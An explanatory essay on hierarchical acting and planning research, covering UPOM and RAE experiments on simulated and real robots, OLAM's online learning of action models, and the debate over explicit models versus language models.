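An actor may not have time for thorough simulation, so Patra and colleagues trained small neural networks on UPOM's results. They generated random tasks, ran RAE with UPOM on them, and recorded UPOM's choices and its scores for the options.

One network learns to predict which method UPOM would choose for a given task and state. RAE can use it instead of the planner when there is no time to simulate. Other networks make choices that the method leaves open, such as which robot to use. On examples held back from training, the first network picked the same method as UPOM between 65% and 91% of the time, depending on the domain.

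Another network estimates the score that a method would eventually reach, so UPOM can stop a rollout early and use the estimate for the rest. With these estimates, 50 rollouts of depth five took about 88% less computing time than 1,000 rollouts without a depth limit. None of these networks learns new methods or what the actions do.

### Experiments with simulated robots

Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Acting, Planning, and Learning in Hierarchical Operational Models*, tested the system in four simulated domains. Robots fetched objects without running out of charge, explored unknown terrain, carried supplies to injured people, or moved objects through doors, some of which closed unless another robot held them open. The researchers ran 50 random problems in each domain, 20 times each.

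RAE was more efficient with UPOM than alone in all four domains, at 95% confidence. It also completed a larger share of its tasks, but at 95% confidence only in fetching and rescue, and at 85% in the other two. When UPOM used shorter rollouts and learned estimates, RAE was still more efficient than alone in every domain, at 95% confidence in three and 90% in fetching. Even without planning, RAE did better with the network that imitates UPOM's choices than with the fixed order.

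The longer article by Patra and colleagues added a warehouse domain and varied the number of rollouts, with 2,500 runs per domain for each setting. Five rollouts gave most of the gain in efficiency and sharply reduced retries. The success rate rose more gradually up to 250 rollouts, and further rollouts made no significant difference. Planning improved the success rate most in domains with dead ends, where, for example, a robot can be stranded with a flat battery far from its charger. It helped less when several tasks interfered with each other. In the warehouse, efficiency and the success rate both fell slightly at 250 rollouts.

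These results show that looking ahead beats a fixed order of methods, but they don't show how UPOM compares with other planning approaches. The only other planner tested was RAEplan, an earlier program from the same group, which took more than twice as long. Patra and colleagues left out planners that don't use hierarchies because they thought a fair comparison would be very difficult. The simulations also favor UPOM, because RAE acted in a simulated world too and the planner received that world's state without simplification. The tests therefore reveal little about the errors that a real camera or gripper would introduce.

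### A real robot collecting objects

In *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (2025), Lima, Vinci and colleagues ran RAE and UPOM on a physical robot for the first time. Mobipick, a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera, had to find up to four objects on two tables and take them to a third. It could carry them one by one or several at a time in a box.

They changed UPOM in two ways that address weaknesses described above. A rollout that fails now keeps the value of the objects it has already delivered, and RAE can try the same method again a limited number of times. They also replaced the efficiency score with one that rewards each delivered object, with a higher reward for earlier delivery. UPOM ran 100 rollouts for each choice, which took about a second. Each trial was a single run:

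| Trial | Objects delivered | Score | Acting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box available | 4 of 4 | 47.45 | 500 s |
| No box | 4 of 4 | 32.09 | 549 s |
| Objects far apart | 2 of 4 | 27.69 | 359 s |
| Arm stopped | 3 of 4 | 27.49 | 396 s |
| Navigation failed | 3 of 4 | 35.83 | 453 s |
| Object not recognised | 3 of 4 | 32.73 | 425 s |

The first trial is the best evidence that the planning was useful. Using the box earned no reward, but UPOM found that it would deliver the valuable objects sooner. The navigation trial shows how RAE recovers from failure. After three failed attempts to reach one table, RAE sent the robot to the other, and the robot later returned to collect objects from the first. When a cable caught on the arm and triggered an emergency stop, RAE kept retrying but could continue only after an operator freed the cable.

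In at least three of the four incomplete trials, the robot missed objects because it never detected them. UPOM can't plan to collect an object that is missing from its state, so more rollouts wouldn't have helped. UPOM also wasn't useful at the start of a trial, because looking for objects earned no reward and the early rollouts ended before any object was delivered. Lima and colleagues didn't run the robot with RAE alone and had only six single runs, so we can't tell how much UPOM improved the robot's performance.

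### What people have to supply

People write the methods. The search-and-rescue domain needed 16 methods for eight tasks, plus 14 kinds of action. One expert spent about three months developing a prototype that helps computer networks recover from cyberattacks, though some of that time was spent waiting for missing software features. UPOM does save the expert from deciding in advance which method is best in each situation.

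They also have to supply the simulation. On Mobipick, every low-level routine needed a simulated version, an estimate of its cost and chance of success, and a way to detect whether it had worked. A detailed physical simulator predicts outcomes better, but it can be too slow to run hundreds of times per decision. Patra and colleagues suggest that simple probabilities are usually good enough, and their experiments support this for simulated worlds.

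Neither program can invent a new method. If ice on the quay makes every available way of moving a car unsafe, UPOM may predict that all of them will fail, but it can't work out from general knowledge that the driver should go more slowly. Patra and colleagues also recommend specialised scheduling software for allocating many resources over a long period in a predictable environment, such as assigning a month's arrivals to the harbour's storage areas.

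## Learning the models, and the case for explicit models

MBP, RAE and UPOM all work from models that people have to write. The standing objection to model-based AI is that writing these models takes too much expert time and that the models contain mistakes. Researchers in the field largely accept this. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes engineering action models as a main bottleneck. In the third textbook, Ghallab and colleagues go further and say that it is usually impossible to write a complete and correct model, and that even a good one needs updating when the environment changes.

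Traverso's answer is to let the actor learn the model. He developed this approach with Luciano Serafini, Alfonso Gerevini, Alessandro Saetti and Leonardo Lamanna, whose doctoral thesis he co-advised.

### What a record of past actions can teach

The simplest source is a trace, a record of the actions an actor performed and the states before and after each one. Three rules extract a model from it. A fact that was false when the action succeeded can't be a precondition. A fact that is false afterwards can't be an effect. A fact that was false before and true afterwards must be an effect. For an action a, with s the state before and s′ the state after, this gives

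∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

where the unions and intersections run over all the times the action succeeded.

Ghallab and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with a robot that picks up a load, drives to another place, unloads and drives back. If the trace ends before the return journey, the robot was loaded every time it drove, so the learner keeps "loaded" as a possible precondition of driving. A single empty journey would rule it out. Successes never prove that an action needs some fact, so the lower bound on preconditions is the empty set. A failure can prove it, for example when unloading fails and "loaded" is the only candidate precondition that is false.

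### How OLAM plans its own experiments

A learner that chooses its own actions doesn't depend on being given an informative trace. *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) presents OLAM, a program that learns this way. PDDL is the standard language for planning domains. OLAM receives a list of objects, the names of the actions, and the names of the facts that can be true of those objects, but no information about what any action requires or changes. It can observe the whole state at any time.

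OLAM starts from the most cautious assumption, that an action requires every fact that could apply to the objects involved, and it treats no effect as certain. Suppose that four facts can hold of a door: the robot is *near* it, it is *closed*, it is *open*, and the light above it is on (*lit*). OLAM initially lists all four as preconditions of opening the door, even though a door is never both closed and open. It then experiments:

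| Attempt | True beforehand | Result | What OLAM learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near, closed, lit | Door opens | The action doesn't require *open*; it makes *open* true and *closed* false |
| 2 | near, closed | Door opens | The action doesn't require *lit*, and doesn't turn on the light |
| 3 | closed | Failure | The action requires *near* |
| 4 | near, open | Failure | The action requires *closed* |

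The first attempt doesn't show whether opening the door also turns on the light, because the light was already on. Trying it in the dark settles both questions about the light. Failures can be less clear. If the robot had first failed while standing far from a door that was already open, OLAM would have learned only that the action requires *near* or *closed* or both. It stores such combinations and tests the facts separately when it can. What OLAM learns applies to doors in general, so the robot doesn't have to repeat the experiments on each one.

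To choose the next experiment, OLAM looks for a state in which some action would be informative. The state may lack a combination of the action's supposed preconditions whose absence hasn't yet caused a failure, or it may satisfy all of them, so that the action might reveal a new effect. OLAM gives a description of such states as a goal to Fast Downward, a classical planner, which uses the model learned so far to find a way there. For the second attempt, the plan would be to close the door and switch off the light, if OLAM has already learned enough about those two actions. If a step fails, OLAM learns from the failure and plans again. It stops when it can't find a route to an informative state with its current model.

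### What the proofs cover

OLAM always stops, because every round either eliminates a possibility or establishes something new, and each can happen only finitely many times. Lamanna and his co-authors also prove that, from the state where it stops and with the objects it has, the learned model allows exactly the plans that work in the real environment, so if a complete planner finds no plan with the model, none exists. OLAM also returns a more cautious model, which assumes that an action makes a fact false unless OLAM has ruled that out. Plans made with this model work from any state and with any set of objects, but a planner using it may miss some solutions.

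The phrase "from the state in which it stops" is an important restriction. If forcing the door always jams it, a robot that tries this early may find that it can't learn anything else and stop with a model that is correct about the hall where it is stuck. Ghallab and colleagues therefore claim completeness only for domains that an actor can explore safely, without irreversible actions or traps.

OLAM also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the gripper slipped during the second attempt, OLAM would infer that opening a door requires light and would never repeat that test. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the nondeterministic domains for which Traverso and his colleagues built MBP.

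### Results on 23 planning domains

Lamanna and his co-authors tested OLAM on 23 standard domains, comparing the models it learned with the simulators' true models. Averaged over the domains, 92% of the preconditions and effects it learned were real (precision), and it learned 99% of the real ones (recall). A version that explored at random scored only 45% and 63%, so OLAM's accuracy depended largely on how it chose its experiments. In 14 domains OLAM needed only one small problem to learn the model, and it never needed more than five.

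Recall was perfect in every domain except one about planetary rovers, where some actions both add and delete the same fact, a case OLAM's assumptions rule out. The precision errors were unnecessary preconditions that were true in every state OLAM could reach. For example, in a building where nobody can switch off the lights, OLAM would keep *lit* as a precondition of opening doors. This is harmless there, but a robot using the model in a dark building would not open any doors.

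On 13 domains, OLAM was at least as accurate as FAMA, a leading program that learns from ready-made traces, and it was faster on all of them. In every domain except the rover one, it also performed fewer actions than FAMA's traces contained. But unlike FAMA, OLAM can't work with incomplete observations. All the tests used worlds already described in PDDL, so they don't show how often real workplaces have such tidy models.

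### Missing facts, noise and camera images

Traverso's group later relaxed the requirement that the actor observe everything. In *Lifted action models learning from partial traces*, Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues (2025) use logical rules to fill in some of the facts missing from the traces, then learn each action's preconditions and effects from what remains visible before and after it. On a large set of benchmarks, their method outperformed a leading alternative, and planners solved problems much more effectively with the models it learned.

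They also prove properties that they say no other method provides. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) nevertheless describes the approach as lacking guarantees. The disagreement may be about which properties count as guarantees. For traces that contain errors, Lamanna and Serafini (2024) use a probabilistic method in *Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces*. It can select the most probable domain, so that one bad observation doesn't eliminate the correct one.

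In all this work, somebody still has to supply the vocabulary. OLAM receives as input whether a door is *lit*, whereas a robot gets an image from a camera. Ghallab and colleagues describe several of the group's attempts to connect such facts to sensor data. PAL estimates how likely each sensor reading is in each state, and uses this to infer where the actor is. OGAMUS turns sensor data into symbolic facts and adds new objects to the model as the robot discovers them. In another project, the robot plans how to gather images that train a neural network to recognise properties of objects. A follow-up learns the conditions under which that recognition is reliable.

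In *Online Learning of Object-Centric Symbolic Models in Partially Observable Environments*, Lamanna, Serafini and Traverso (2026) have the agent learn the vocabulary for objects and their properties, in addition to the effects of actions and the link between that vocabulary and observations. The agent could then plan for tasks that nobody had specified in advance. It outperformed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, with significantly less training.

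Other groups are also trying to learn models without a given vocabulary. In *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces alone*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025) recover the facts themselves from sequences of actions, without observing the states. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiebaux learn from images of the states, without observing the actions.

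### Traverso's argument for explicit models

Learning makes explicit models cheaper, but an actor could also learn what to do directly, without any model that people can read. Traverso's own public statements are mostly about combining approaches. In the summary that FBK gives of his March 2023 article on "Integrative AI", he wants European AI to be "less muscular" than American or Chinese AI, more creative, and better at combining technologies so that people and machines can work together. The detailed case for explicit models is in the 2025 textbook, so it is a joint position with Ghallab and Nau. It rests on four premises:

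1. An actor that faces varied tasks has to predict the consequences of its actions.
2. People can verify an explicit model, and safety-critical systems need this.
3. An actor with an explicit model can explain what it is doing.
4. Physical experience is too scarce and expensive for an actor to learn everything by trial and error.

Ghallab and colleagues recommend learning without explicit models for low-level skills such as grasping, with extra checks. Michela Milano is more critical in her foreword, where she complains that some researchers mistakenly equate AI with deep learning.

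Early studies found that language models did worse than planners on classical benchmarks such as stacking blocks. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso call the comparison uninformative because only the planner receives a complete formal problem. As a counterexample, they cite a request to an early version of GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. No classical planner could take this request as input, but GPT-4 gave a reasonable plan with advice about fragile objects.

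### Does prediction need an explicit model?

The chapter on language models, finished in October 2024, describes them as statistical predictors of the next word, with no causal support for their predictions and no ability to search. This description has dated badly. Agents built on language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that varied tasks need a hand-written or symbolic model.

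Ghallab and colleagues themselves cite evidence for the same conclusion. Researchers trained a language model only on records of Othello games, and it learned to produce legal moves. When they probed its parameters, they seemed to find the layout of the board and the effect of each move. So an actor may well need to predict, but a network can apparently learn a predictive model that nobody wrote and nobody can easily read.

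Explicit models don't guarantee good predictions either. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) complained that planning researchers put more effort into faster search than into models that predict better.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in software. An agent can usually run its program, read the error message and try again, while a robot that has jammed a door can't. Success at long software tasks is therefore weaker evidence of how well an agent would do at tasks where the first mistake can't be corrected.

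### Guarantees, explanations and data

The case for guarantees has held up much better. Subbarao Kambhampati argued in *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models can answer almost any query, but "with nary a guarantee". He also denied that they reason or plan at all, which is hard to maintain now, but his point about guarantees doesn't depend on that. A good test score shows only what a system did in the test environments, whereas a strong solution reaches the goal under every outcome in its model, including outcomes that have never occurred.

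Such a proof can be trusted only as far as the model is accurate, and the accuracy of a model learned by OLAM depends on whether observation is complete and actions are deterministic, as OLAM assumes.

A guarantee also doesn't require the actor to plan with the explicit model. Checking a classical plan only requires simulating its steps, which is much easier than finding a plan. Kambhampati's tutorial *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning* (2024) recommended having the language model propose plans while external verifiers check them and return any errors they find. This is a strong argument for having an explicit model to check plans against, but a weaker one for building the whole actor around it.

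The case for explicit models is more mixed when it comes to explanation. A classical planner can show why each step is in the plan. For example, the robot opens the door because it can't enter unless the door is open. But UPOM recommends a method because that method scored best in many random simulations, which doesn't explain much to a dock worker. Today's language models readily explain why one event leads to another, and many of their explanations are correct, although Ghallab and colleagues say that language models can't do this. But a plausible explanation may not describe the computation that produced the choice, whereas anyone can check a planner's causal chain against the planner's model.

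As for data, the textbook's chapter on robot learning points out that robots have nothing like the web's text and images to learn from, and that their experiments are expensive and hard to repeat. OLAM's results and the 2026 comparison with reinforcement learning support the premise, at least in simulation. The premise is weaker when the alternative is a language model that has already been trained, because a new task may need only a few examples in the prompt. Training such a model takes a great deal of energy (the textbook cites an estimate of 1.3 gigawatt-hours for GPT-3), but the trained model serves many users and tasks. The premise remains plausible for handling physical objects, where data from the web is less useful.

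### Language models that write the domain

A language model can also write the planning domain. It takes an ordinary description of the hall and the door and produces the preconditions and effects of *open* and *enter* in a formal language. A classical planner then finds the plan. This combines the language model's broad knowledge with the planner's reliable search and reduces the work of modelling, which was the main objection to planners.

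In *Large Language Models for Acting and Planning*, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) call such uses promising. They list several other combinations, such as having the language model sketch a plan to guide the planner's search, or having it identify the type of problem and call a suitable planner. They report that several language models have produced correct domains from ordinary descriptions, but warn that most of this work had been tested only on limited domains, and that researchers usually did not address correctness or checked it with only a few tests.

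Making the domain correct is the hard part, because a planner will use whatever domain it receives, even one that omits the risk that forcing a door will jam it. Kambhampati's tutorial therefore keeps people involved when language models supply the domain.

An actor could instead test the draft by experiment, but OLAM can't simply start from it. OLAM's updates only delete preconditions, so it would never restore a precondition that the language model had left out. It would be safer for OLAM to start from its usual cautious assumptions and use the draft to decide which experiments to try first and which to avoid, such as forcing the only door.
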